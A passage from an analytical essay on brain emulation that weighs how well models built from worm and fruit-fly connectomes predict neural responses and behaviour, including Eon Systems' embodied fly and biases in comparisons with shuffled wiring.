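*The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) used gene activity to map possible signalling by dopamine-like chemicals and some neuropeptides, most of it between neurons not connected by synapses. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) gave a much fuller map for neuropeptides, linking neurons that make a peptide to neurons with a matching receptor. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists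 have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that neurons have, on average, more connections in the neuropeptide network than in the synaptic one.

These are possible connections, since a cell may make a peptide but rarely release it, or release too little to reach a distant receptor. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides. Maps of gene activity could help to add them, but that would not support the strong claim, because such maps are additional data that neither a connectome nor a faster computer provides.

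### Fitting the wiring to the measured responses

It would be easy to conclude that the worm's connectome is nearly useless for predicting its activity. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, showed otherwise, using Randi and colleagues' own recordings. In outline, their model is:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + noise

Here x lists the activity of every neuron, u is the stimulation, and B determines how the stimulation affects each neuron. The entry A_ij is the influence of neuron j on neuron i, which must be zero unless the connectome contains a synapse between them. The researchers fitted the remaining entries to part of the data, stimulated each simulated neuron, and compared the responses with those of worms left out of the fitting.

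The model predicted these responses 92 per cent as well as responses from another group of worms did. Worms differ, so one group's responses predict another's only imperfectly. If the correlation between the two groups were 0.5, for instance, the model's would be 0.46. The model also predicted responses between neurons with no direct synapse, by passing the signal through intermediate cells. It did much worse with shuffled wiring, and allowing extra connections did not improve it. Andrew Leifer, who led both studies, told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

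This is good evidence that the wiring matters, but weaker evidence that peptides don't, because a fitted model can attribute their effects to synapses. For example, a path of two weak synapses connects RID to one of the neurons that respond to it, and the fit could make those synapses strong enough to account for the whole response. The model would then predict the response correctly in ordinary worms but overestimate it in the mutants, which lose much of it. Creamer told The Transmitter that signalling outside synapses may be very important for individual connections, and that variation between worms could hide some of it.

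The model is also linear, so its average response to stimulating two neurons together is always the sum of its responses to stimulating each alone. Real neurons often don't add inputs this way, and neither does the two-neuron circuit that selects between its inputs. Randi and colleagues stimulated one neuron at a time, so their data can't show how far the worm's responses depart from this sum.

Even so, the contrast between the two studies counts against premise 4. Their scores are not on the same scale, but both used the connectome, and the model that learned its connection strengths from living worms was far more successful. That model needed little computing power. If A covered every possible connection among all 302 neurons, it would have 91,204 entries, most of them zero.

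### Whether the worm is an unfair test

Supporters of brain emulation can reply that the worm is an unusually hard case. Most of its neurons transmit smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so a modeller can't reduce a cell to a list of spike times, and a small error in one cell's voltage can affect the next cell rather than vanishing below a spiking threshold. To record those voltages with an electrode, an experimenter has to immobilize the worm, cut through its tough outer layer and measure one or a few cells at a time. Chemical signals that spread by diffusion may also matter more in such a small animal. Randi and colleagues suggest that the larger brains of mammals might limit the speed and reach of peptides.

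The effort has also been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation for any species. In 2021 Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, called for an equivalent of the Allen Institute devoted to the worm. As of September 2025, no such organization existed.

These are fair reasons not to treat the worm as proof that emulation is impossible, but none of them is a shortage of computing power. Graded voltages are a problem because few of the worm's neurons have well-measured models, so premise 1 fails. Peptides count against premise 3. More money would mostly have gone to microscopes and experiments, since suitable computers were already cheap. So the reply doesn't support the strong claim, and making it means, in practice, giving that claim up.

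The lack of a worm emulation doesn't refute the weak claim, because nobody has ever had complete data on a worm, so whether such data would be enough is untested.

Mammals may be somewhat easier to model from their wiring than the worm is, because they have spiking neurons and larger brains. But mammals also have neuropeptides, including in the cortex, and experimenters can record only a small fraction of their neurons. Even if the worm's particular difficulties explain past failures, they give no reason to expect success in a mouse.

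### The plan to measure every neuron

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, propose to collect the missing data. Konrad Kording, who helped to simulate the games processor, is one of the 37 authors. Engineers already had a rule for each transistor's behaviour, and the new plan is to find one for every neuron in the worm:

1. Breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light. Most worms would then have one, two or three such neurons, in random combinations.
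2. Use an automated system of tiny channels to place ten paralysed worms side by side under a microscope that scans them all about ten times a second.
3. Flash the light, record every neuron, and identify the cells by their coloured labels.
4. For each neuron, train an artificial network to predict its output from the activity of all the cells that affect it, including those that reach it through peptides.
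5. Connect the trained networks to one another and to a simulated body in a simulated environment.

Haspel and colleagues estimate that this requires about 900,000 seconds of recording, for example ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. (That is 250 hours, though they give it as 250 days.) Recording ten worms at a time would take 9,000 batches. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain, because nobody knows how complicated a worm neuron's rule is. In a test on a simulated network of 100 neurons, stimulating cells during the recording reduced the prediction error much more than recording for longer did.

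They would judge the finished model by whether it crawls, feeds, lays eggs, defecates and mates as worms do, including under new stimuli and after disturbances. Hundreds of simulated worms should also vary as much as hundreds of real ones. They leave out learning because it takes longer than the recordings. A successful model would therefore emulate the worm only over short periods and at the level of whole neurons, since the trained networks need not work like the channels inside a cell.

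Pooling data from so many animals may produce a model that behaves like none of them. Zanichelli and colleagues note that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Suppose a reflex depends on a neuron's excitability multiplied by the strength of a synapse. One worm has values of 1 and 4 and another has 4 and 1, so the product is 4 in both. A model with the average values, 2.5 and 2.5, would have a product of 6.25 and behave like neither worm. Haspel and colleagues would draw values from the measured range instead of averaging them, but drawing each value separately could still give 4 and 4, a product of 16. They list whether such linked differences matter as an open question.

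If the plan worked, it would strongly support the weak claim in one animal, because a modest computer would be simulating a worm from sufficient data. Nobody could repeat these measurements on a human brain, where a single cortical neuron has around 10,000 inputs. Haspel and colleagues hope instead to map the molecules in some of the recorded worms, learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its molecules and connections, and apply the method to larger brains. That method would have to work on spiking neurons, even though modellers would have developed it mostly on non-spiking ones.

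## What models built from the fruit fly's wiring can predict

Combining the worm's real wiring with typical values for everything unmeasured gave poor predictions of its neurons' responses. The same method has worked much better in the fruit fly, and its success there is the best evidence for premise 3.

### A whole-brain model with one free number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of the adult fly's brain from the FlyWire map. It has 127,400 neurons, all of them identical leaky integrate-and-fire units that spike when their voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest. Each follows two equations:

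τ_m·v' = g − (v − V_rest)

τ_s·g' = −g

Here v is the voltage and g is the combined input from the neuron's synapses, also in millivolts. The time constants τ_m and τ_s are 20 and 5 milliseconds. When another neuron spikes, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

Δg = s × n × 0.275 millivolts

Here n is the number of synapses from the sending neuron to the receiving one. The sign s is +1 if the sending neuron's predicted transmitter excites and −1 if it inhibits. A spike that arrives through ten synapses raises the voltage by at most 0.43 millivolts, so about 160 synapses have to act at the same time to make a resting neuron spike.

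Earlier fly models and recordings supplied every value except the strength of a single synapse, 0.275 millivolts. The researchers chose this number so that sugar would activate a motor neuron involved in feeding, and found that changing it by 30 per cent made little difference, according to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026). The model therefore tests premise 3 in its more ambitious sense.

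Every neuron in the model is silent until the modeller activates some of them. To imitate the taste of sugar, Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons on the fly's mouthparts spike 10 to 200 times a second. At the highest rate, 455 neurons responded. One was MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the base of the proboscis, the tube through which a fly feeds. The researchers then activated each of the 200 most responsive neurons alone to find out which could make MN9 spike. They also silenced each one while the sugar-sensing neurons were active to see which MN9 depended on. The model predicted that 47 neurons could each start feeding and that 14 of these were also necessary for feeding.

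The researchers had been waiting for the wiring map rather than for faster hardware. Storing a 32-bit number for each of the fly brain's 50 million synapses takes 0.2 gigabytes, which desktop computers could hold long before 2024.

### How the predictions fared in living flies

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91 per cent were correct. The largest group of predictions concerned 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. The researchers used light to activate each type in living flies and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and ten did. Four of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect also lifted it.

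That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 per cent, but most types have no effect on the proboscis. Answering "no effect" every time would have been correct for 92 of them, or 87 per cent. More impressively, the model found ten of the 14 types that do lift the proboscis, with only one false alarm. Eleven types picked at random would have included one or two of the 14. On its predictions outside this experiment, the model was 84 per cent accurate.

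Some of those remaining predictions would have been hard to get right by luck. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits feeding, although biologists had thought these neurons helped attract flies to low concentrations of salt. It also predicted that this inhibition would be too weak to stop the response to concentrated sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons would stop it. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions. The model also predicted that six neurons were necessary for extending the proboscis to water, and silencing five of them in flies weakened that response.

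The model also made a correct prediction about grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. One group makes 103 synapses onto it and the other makes 78. The simulation of the whole network predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings from flies matched this prediction. Someone comparing only the direct synapse counts would have expected both groups to activate it. In the model, the second group also activates three inhibitory neurons that suppress aBN1, but the researchers have not yet tested this explanation in flies.

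The model's mistakes have plausible causes. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicted no effect. Phantom inhibits a second cell type, which inhibits a third that drives feeding. The second type is probably active in a living fly, so shutting it off frees the third from inhibition, but in the model it is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another cell type, Usnea, probably acts through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. In Usnea cells alone, the researchers disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides, and this impaired feeding as much as silencing the cells did.

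The model also omits the neurons' shapes, gap junctions, cells that don't spike, and internal states such as hunger. Shiu and colleagues warn that its firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. They mostly tested whether a neuron responds or a muscle moves, whereas Randi and colleagues scored their worm model on the size of each response. A fly model whose responses were all twice as large as the real ones could still pass many of the fly tests, so the difference between the fly and worm results is partly due to the tests.

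### Training a visual system to detect motion

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, kept the wiring fixed but used training to set the missing values. They modelled part of the optic lobe, which processes what one eye sees. The lobe consists of several hundred nearly identical columns, so they pieced together the wiring of one column from several partial maps and repeated it 721 times. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

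Many of these neurons do not spike, so the model uses smoothly varying voltages:

τ_i·V_i' = −V_i + E_i + Σ_j s_ij·α_ij·n_ij·max(0, V_j)

The number of synapses, n_ij, comes from the map, and the sign, s_ij, comes from data on transmitters and receptors. The unknowns are each neuron's time constant τ_i and resting voltage E_i, and the strength per synapse α_ij. The researchers assumed that all neurons of one type are alike and that synapses between the same two types are equally strong, which left only 734 numbers to find.

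They found them by training the model on a task. Film clips stimulated its light-sensing cells, and a small added network used the activity of cells further along in the model to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. The added network received only one instant of activity at a time. Detecting motion requires comparing different instants, so the fly model had to make that comparison. The training adjusted both networks to reduce errors in the estimates, without using any recordings of neural activity.

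Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Physiologists had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to darkening, and the ten models' typical prediction was correct for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the fly's two well-known families of motion detectors, T4 and T5, detect motion, that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and that the cells that provide their input do not respond more to any one direction. However, the simulated version of one of those input cells, Tm4, responded to brief flashes in the opposite way from the real cell.

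The researchers then removed information to see what the predictions depended on:

- With full wiring but random values for the 734 unknowns, the models still predicted which cells prefer brightening or darkening, but did poorly on motion.
- With training but only a list of which cell types connect, the predictions were poor. The models needed to know which individual cells connect, and where those cells are in the visual field.
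- With individual connections and their signs but no synapse counts, training produced direction-selective cells in the right places, but they often preferred the wrong direction.

The wiring and the signs of the connections were enough to separate light from dark, but not to detect motion. Detecting motion also required giving the model a task, and the researchers could choose the right one only because decades of experiments had shown that this circuit detects motion. They state that neither a circuit's connections nor its task uniquely determines how it works.

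Training on the right task barely favoured the right mechanism. T4c cells in living flies respond to upward motion. The 50 trained models fell into three groups, in which T4c cells preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The correct group did best, but the group with the opposite preference was only 0.4 per cent worse. Recording from one T4c cell would identify the correct group much more convincingly. It would also show how two of the cell's inputs behave, because the models link the inputs' behaviour to the cell's preferred direction.

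This method helps the hardware argument by turning some of the missing physiology into a computing problem. Faster computers can train larger models, but researchers still have to know what task to train them on. Nobody could define the tasks of most regions of a human brain as precisely as motion detection, and a program can't score how well a model thinks like a particular person without data on that person.

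Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when the method should work, using artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits. They copied each network's connections and trained the copy on the same task. The activity of matching neurons in the original and the copy had a typical correlation of 0.85 when the network had 10 per cent of all possible connections, and 0.38 when it had 80 per cent. Brains have sparse connections, so this is encouraging, although the method again assumes that the modeller knows the task.

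### Recovering a compass from irregular wiring

The ring of cells that tracks a fly's heading is a harder test of whether wiring determines function. In theory, a bump of activity can stay anywhere on such a ring only if the connections are finely balanced. Otherwise the bump drifts towards a few particular headings, and the fly loses track of its heading. The mapped connections are irregular enough that they might cause this drift.

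*From Synapses to Dynamics* (Duan, Dong and Fiete, 2025) started with the raw connections and used machine learning to estimate what the map leaves out, such as synaptic gains, thresholds and time constants. Each cell type had one set of values, so training could not correct each neuron's irregularities separately. The resulting network held its bump reliably and moved it by the right amount across a range of turning speeds, so the irregular wiring was good enough for a compass once training had adjusted a few values.

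Without such training, the wiring makes a compass possible but does not guarantee one. Liu tried many settings for the unmeasured physiology, and the real wiring held a bump in 42 per cent of them. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that differences between reconstructions of this circuit are enough to break trained models of it. Trained values that work with only one reconstruction probably compensate for some of its errors.

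### An untrained brain and nerve cord

Minnick and colleagues applied Shiu and colleagues' equations and parameter values, unchanged, to a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord. Their model has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. They activated 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour and judged the results by criteria they had written down beforehand. Seven passed, including the effects of sugar and bitter tastes on MN9 and the pathway that triggers escape from an approaching object.

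The results suggest that this kind of model works when a pathway supplies a large enough share of its target neuron's input synapses. Pathways onto a single identified neuron transmitted their signal if they supplied at least about 2 per cent of those synapses, and failed to if they supplied 0.03 per cent or less. The exact boundary depends on the strength Shiu and colleagues chose for each synapse.

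Other failures came from physiology that the model left out. The giant fibre, the fly's escape neuron, makes only 13 ordinary synapses onto the motor neuron for jumping. These make up 0.5 per cent of the motor neuron's input, and the giant fibre could not activate it in the model. In living flies, gap junctions also connect the two neurons. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection to represent these junctions, the giant fibre could activate the motor neuron.

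Two of the seven successes are also weaker than they seem. Both involve steering neurons, which passed because activating one on the left or right increased leg activity on the same side. In the simulated body, that turns the fly away from the activated side, but living flies turn towards it. One of the two, DNa02, steers living flies partly by shortening the strides on its own side, but the model is silent without input and so has no activity to reduce. With weak background input to every neuron, DNa02 did reduce activity on its own side, but not quite enough to pass.

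The model simulated the sense of smell even less accurately. In a living fly, 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the brain's centre for learning about odours, respond to any one smell. In the model, 68 per cent responded, mostly the same cells for different smells, and they kept firing after the smell had gone. Neurons in a loop excited one another too strongly, because the model treats a signal that passes largely through gap junctions in the fly as full-strength chemical excitation. The software that predicts transmitters had also labelled an important inhibitory neuron as excitatory. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, warns that such labelling errors carry over into a simulation's activity. Correcting the label was not enough, and the researchers also had to cut one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its strength, a value they chose because it matched recordings from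 flies.

They also connected the original network, without that correction, to a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources across nine arenas, compared with 18 per cent for a rewired version. But a hand-written rule determined the turning direction by comparing the odour on the fly's left and right. The brain model supplied a single number for how attractive the odour was, and the body model supplied the gait.

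In a smaller test with three sources, removing the odour-learning centre from the model left the fly unable to reach any of them. When the researchers replaced the missing number with a constant, 1.44, the fly reached all three every time. The wiring had carried a signal through four layers of neurons and given it the right sign, which is a success for an untrained model. But a constant also guides the fly to the sources in this task, so the high score is not evidence that the wiring computes a route to food.

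### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, presented it in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He credited the result to the connections, weights based on synapse counts, the signs of the synapses, and integrate-and-fire neurons.

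Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, lists more components. The team combined Shiu and colleagues' brain model with Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model and NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain model and commands back to the body. A living fly's brain sends commands to the nerve cord through more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon used a few of these, plus the motor neurons for feeding, and did not model the nerve cord.

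| What the fly does | What the brain model contributes | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | activity of one neuron, oDN1, sets the forward speed | controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs |
| Steering | activity of the neurons DNa01 and DNa02 | hand-chosen rules turn it into changes of direction |
| Grooming | simulated dust activates touch neurons, which activate grooming neurons | controllers produce the movements |
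| Feeding | taste neurons activate MN9 | the program treats MN9's activity as feeding |
| Seeing | the visual model's output enters the brain model | it has little effect on behaviour, and Eon calls it "decorative" |

The brain model therefore helps select what the fly does and how fast, while other software handles almost everything about how it moves. Of everything in the video, the connectome explains least about the fly's natural six-legged walk, which is also the most impressive part.

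Andregg did not say what "91% behavior accuracy" measured. The number matches the share of Shiu and colleagues' 164 predictions that were correct, but those predictions came from a brain model without a body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* says the same earlier model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, which matches the 101 correct predictions out of 106 in the proboscis experiment. If these are the sources, neither figure measures how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Eon's technical account gives no such measurement.

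The announcement drew strong criticism, including from people close to the company. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, wrote that he had advised against claiming an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed definitions and tests of success. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, one of the scientists behind the visual model, said that a random network might make Eon's fly walk just as well, the same point Brunton and colleagues made about their worm-driven fly. Philip Shiu, who built the brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

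Turaga is right about walking, because the trained controllers would produce a natural gait whatever network set the speed. His objection is weaker for feeding, because Shiu and colleagues had already found that sugar almost never activated MN9 when they scrambled the synaptic weights. Eon has not published the same comparison for the fly with a body, so nobody can tell how much of that fly's behaviour depends on the real wiring. Eon also says in its technical account that the results do not prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

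Other embodied models have similar problems. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the connectome into a movement controller but then trains the controller, so good walking could come from the training rather than the wiring.

A modelled nerve cord could eventually replace some of these controllers. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, describe earlier simulations in which a circuit of three neurons generated a rhythm for the legs. In their own untrained models of two male flies' nerve cords, opposing leg muscles tended to alternate, as they must for walking. The alternation was modest, scoring 0.31 and 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though the researchers had chosen three overall settings to maximise it. They did not connect these models to a body, so it is unclear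 whether the models' signals could make a fly walk.

### Why the fly may be a favourable case

The best predictions concern behaviour that flies do not have to learn. Their genes produce much the same cell types and connections in every individual, so Shiu and colleagues could test predictions from one fly's map on other flies. These predictions therefore capture what is common to the species. Differences in what individual flies have learned would need a separate test, and their model does not include learning.

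The pathways are also short. Minnick and colleagues found that the sugar-sensing neurons reach MN9 through 38 relay neurons, so a signal can go from taste to movement in two steps. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it will get a two-step pathway right 81 per cent of the time, but a ten-step pathway only 35 per cent of the time. A human brain presumably needs many more steps to remember a conversation or plan a journey than a fly needs to lift its proboscis.

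Errors in one part of a model of the fly's brain may also have little effect on the rest. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* concludes from the wiring that small, independent groups of neurons best describe the brain's activity, and that stimulating one group has little effect on the others. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a similar system of local circuits in the map of the brain and nerve cord. Where neurons strongly excite one another, activity can run away, as in the loop in the sense of smell. Recurrent excitation is common in mammalian cortex, so models of cortex are likely to have more trouble with runaway activity.

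Hunger is easier to model in the fly's taste circuit than in many others. A hungry fly extends its proboscis to sugar, and Shiu and colleagues had found earlier that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons. The modellers set the firing rates of those neurons by hand, so they could represent a hungrier fly by choosing a higher rate. Changing a single input can't represent a state such as fear or sleepiness when that state changes neurons throughout the brain.

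## Whether the measured wiring does better than shuffled wiring

A model built from a connectome can succeed for reasons unrelated to the connectome. Brunton and colleagues' simulated fly walked well under the control of a worm's nervous system, because a separately trained network moved its legs. To test whether the measured connections matter, researchers run the same model on a null wiring, a scrambled version of the connectome. If the scrambled version does just as well, the particular connections did not matter for that task. If it does worse, they may have mattered, but it could also be because the scrambling changed more than the researchers intended, or because they chose the model's other settings to suit the real wiring.

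### What scrambling keeps and what it destroys

The mildest null wiring keeps every connection in place and shuffles only the strengths. Degree-preserving rewiring picks two connections, say from A to B and from C to D, and exchanges their targets, so that A connects to D and C to B. Every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs, but after enough exchanges hardly any original connections remain. A spatially constrained version allows exchanges only between neurons that are close together.

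| Null wiring | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled strengths | which neurons connect, and the overall mix of strengths | which connection has which strength |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | who connects to whom, two-way connections, the length of pathways |
| Spatially constrained rewiring | the same numbers, and roughly where each neuron's partners are | the exact partners |
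| Shuffling cells within a type | how strongly each cell type connects to every other | which individual cell has which connections |

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, compared the male fly's wiring with rewired copies that preserve each neuron's number of connections. They kept the fly's 25.6 million connections, discarded the synapse counts and signs, and trained the strength of every connection from scratch. One task was to add two whole numbers with a sum of at most 100. The fly's wiring solved 93 per cent of new problems and the rewired copies solved 68 per cent. The other task was to match simple English descriptions to sequences of touches, tastes and movements on the fly's legs. The fly's wiring scored 62 per cent and the copies 44 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. In a larger comparison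 on the language task, the fly's wiring scored higher than all 20 rewired copies.

Flies do not add two-digit numbers, so their wiring can't have contained a procedure for it. The network learned the procedure in training, and the wiring made it easier to learn. Nobody knows which feature of the wiring helped. In the real connectome, 30 per cent of connections are matched by one in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5 per cent in the shuffled copies. Shuffling also shortened the average route from the leg senses to the output neurons, from 2.55 steps to 1.38. Cho and colleagues suggest testing shuffled wirings that keep one of these features at a time.

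Scrambled wiring can even look better than the measured wiring if scrambling shortens the route from the senses to movement. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved simulated animals that search for food, with brains based on either a compressed fly connectome or scrambled (null) wirings. After 550 generations, the animals with standard null wirings did better than those with the fly wiring. In the fly, only 0.012 per cent of the output from smell neurons goes directly to the neurons that command movement. Both standard ways of scrambling raised that to more than 10 per cent, which gave the animals a fast reflex towards food.

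When Park scrambled only the interior of the network and left its sensory outputs and motor inputs unchanged, the real and shuffled wirings performed about equally well. Gradually adding the shortcut to the real connectome raised its fitness from 2.37 to 2.93, while rewiring the same kinds of connection without creating shortcuts made no difference. The standard comparison had therefore measured the value of a reflex in this particular game. The difference also appeared late in the run, since average fitness over the whole run, Park's preregistered measure, did not differ between the wirings.

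Rewiring a network changes both which parts are connected and where the strong connections are. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues separated these two changes in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026), using human connectomes from MRI scans that described connections between 83 or 90 brain regions rather than individual neurons. They kept each network fixed and trained only an output layer to predict a signal that depended on the last ten inputs. To isolate the effect of the wiring, they also tested the real connections with shuffled strengths.

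Across 200 adults, the connectomes outperformed degree-preserving shuffled copies by an average of 0.98 standard deviations. The gap fell to 0.70 when the connection strengths in both were shuffled, so the placement of strong connections accounted for 28 per cent of the wiring's apparent advantage. It accounted for 56 and 75 per cent in comparisons with two other kinds of shuffled wiring, which were designed to preserve each region's total connection strength as well.

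In 524 newborns the wiring had a larger advantage, 2.28 standard deviations. But an artificial "small-world" network, with mostly local connections and a few long-distance ones, did as well or better when Bertamini and colleagues matched it to the brains in size and connection strengths, so a few general statistics of the wiring were enough for this task. A very small change in how the researchers trained the output layer also took the newborns' advantage over degree-preserving copies below the usual threshold of significance.

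### Three ways to tune a model before comparing it

Even with a good null wiring, modellers have to choose values for the physiology. They often adjust these until the model with the real wiring works, then use the same values for the null wiring. Liu calls this protocol P1 and compares it with two others:

1. Borrowed tuning (P1) takes the settings at which the real wiring works and gives them to the null wiring. It tests whether physiology that suits one wiring also suits another.
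2. Separate tuning (P2) looks for the best settings for each wiring independently. It tests which wiring can do better under ideal conditions.
3. Constrained tuning (P3) also tunes each wiring separately, but only within the range that independent measurements allow. It comes closest to the biological question, as long as the model still works within that range.

The three can give different answers about the same circuit. Suppose a model has one unmeasured quantity, how excitable its cells are, and a modeller counts it as working if it scores at least 0.85:

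| Excitability | Score with real wiring | Score with null wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With borrowed tuning, both wirings run at the low setting, the only one at which the real wiring works, and the real wiring scores 0.20 higher than the shuffled wiring. With separate tuning, each wiring runs at its best setting, and the real wiring scores 0.10 higher (0.90 against 0.80). If recordings show that the cells are at least moderately excitable, constrained tuning excludes the low setting, and the real wiring scores 0.10 lower (0.70 against 0.80). But the real wiring then fails to reach 0.85 at any permitted setting, so the modeller should ask what is wrong with the model before interpreting the comparison.

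Borrowed tuning can favour the real wiring even when the two wirings are equally good. A setting may pass the test partly because it happens to suit the real wiring, and the null wiring will not share that luck. If the scores follow a bell curve and the modeller selects settings by the real wiring's score, the expected false advantage is

bias = σ(1 − ρ)λ

Here σ is the spread of scores across settings, and ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores. The factor λ depends on how strict the test is, and equals the height of the standard bell curve at the pass mark divided by the fraction of settings that pass. If half of them pass, the pass mark is at the centre of the curve, where the height is 0.40, so λ is 0.40/0.5, or 0.80. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the bias is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.80, or 0.04. If only one setting in ten passes, λ is about 1.75 and the bias rises to 0.09. Separate tuning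 avoids this bias because both wirings have the same chance of getting a lucky score.

Liu measured the bias by labelling one scrambled wiring "real" and comparing it with others scrambled in the same way. There should have been no difference, but borrowed tuning gave the "real" one an average advantage in all six families of null wiring. The advantage was about 0.016 in models of odour learning, where nearly half the settings passed. In one test of the fly's compass, where a tenth passed, it was 0.18, a large part of the actual connectome's 0.42 advantage over that kind of scrambling.

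In several of the fly comparisons, the shuffled network was not tuned separately. Shiu and colleagues tuned synapse strength on the real wiring and used the same value for the scrambled brain. Their control shows that the scrambled brain doesn't work at that value, but it might have worked at another. Minnick and colleagues likewise used the same published values for the real and rewired networks.

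### Odour learning in the mushroom body

Liu applied the three protocols to models of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about odours. The main model has 5,177 Kenyon cells, 96 output neurons and 323 dopamine neurons. Some of the dopamine neurons signal reward and others punishment. The model learns 60 odours one after another and then has to remember which were good and which were bad. Liu ran it with 200 combinations of values for seven unmeasured quantities.

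Accuracy depended on the separation between reward and punishment. When Liu mixed the two groups' connections, accuracy fell by 0.22 under borrowed tuning, 0.40 under separate tuning and 0.22 under constrained tuning. The mixed version did not do better in any of the 200 settings. This makes sense, because a fly that receives the same signal for sugar and for a shock can't learn to treat them differently.

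The result for the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons was much less stable. The real wiring did better than a null wiring that shuffled the Kenyon cells' identities by 0.09 under both borrowed and separate tuning, but worse by 0.09 under constrained tuning.

The result depends on a quantity in the model that has not been measured, the share of α′β′ cells among the Kenyon cells that respond to an odour. This subtype makes up 17.7 per cent of all Kenyon cells. The real wiring learned worse as the share rose. The share did not affect how well the null wiring learned, because shuffling had mixed up the outputs of all the subtypes. The two did about equally well when the share was near 20 per cent. Tuning the model until it learned therefore selected low shares, which favour the real wiring. But biologists report that α′β′ cells are the most excitable subtype, so their share of the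 active cells should be above 17.7 per cent. The real wiring learned well enough to pass in only 26 of the 105 settings in that range.

A published imaging study gives a better estimate of the α′β′ share of active cells. On average, an odour activated about 30 per cent of α′β′ cells, 10 per cent of a second subtype and 7 per cent of a third. These subtypes have 917, 1,771 and 2,489 cells, so about 275, 177 and 174 would be active, and α′β′ cells would make up 44 per cent of them. Liu ran 120 new settings with shares between 34 and 50 per cent. The real wiring passed in only one of them, and its accuracy in remembering the odours was 51 per cent, barely better than guessing. The shuffled wiring passed in about a third of the settings.

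Living flies learn odours with these connections, so the result does not show that the fly's wiring is bad. Either the model must be missing something or the estimate of the share must be wrong. Liu suggests that the model may lack inhibition specific to each subtype or decode the output of the α′β′ cells incorrectly. The 0.09 disadvantage under constrained tuning needs the same caution, although Liu found a similar reversal when repeating the test with new settings and predictions written down beforehand.

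The connections of individual Kenyon cells hardly mattered. Swapping cells of the same subtype made no clear difference in 97 per cent of settings, and rewiring the cells' inputs made none in 99 per cent. For this task, a model built from only the typical connections of each subtype could be about as good as one with the exact wiring.

### The compass needs its ring

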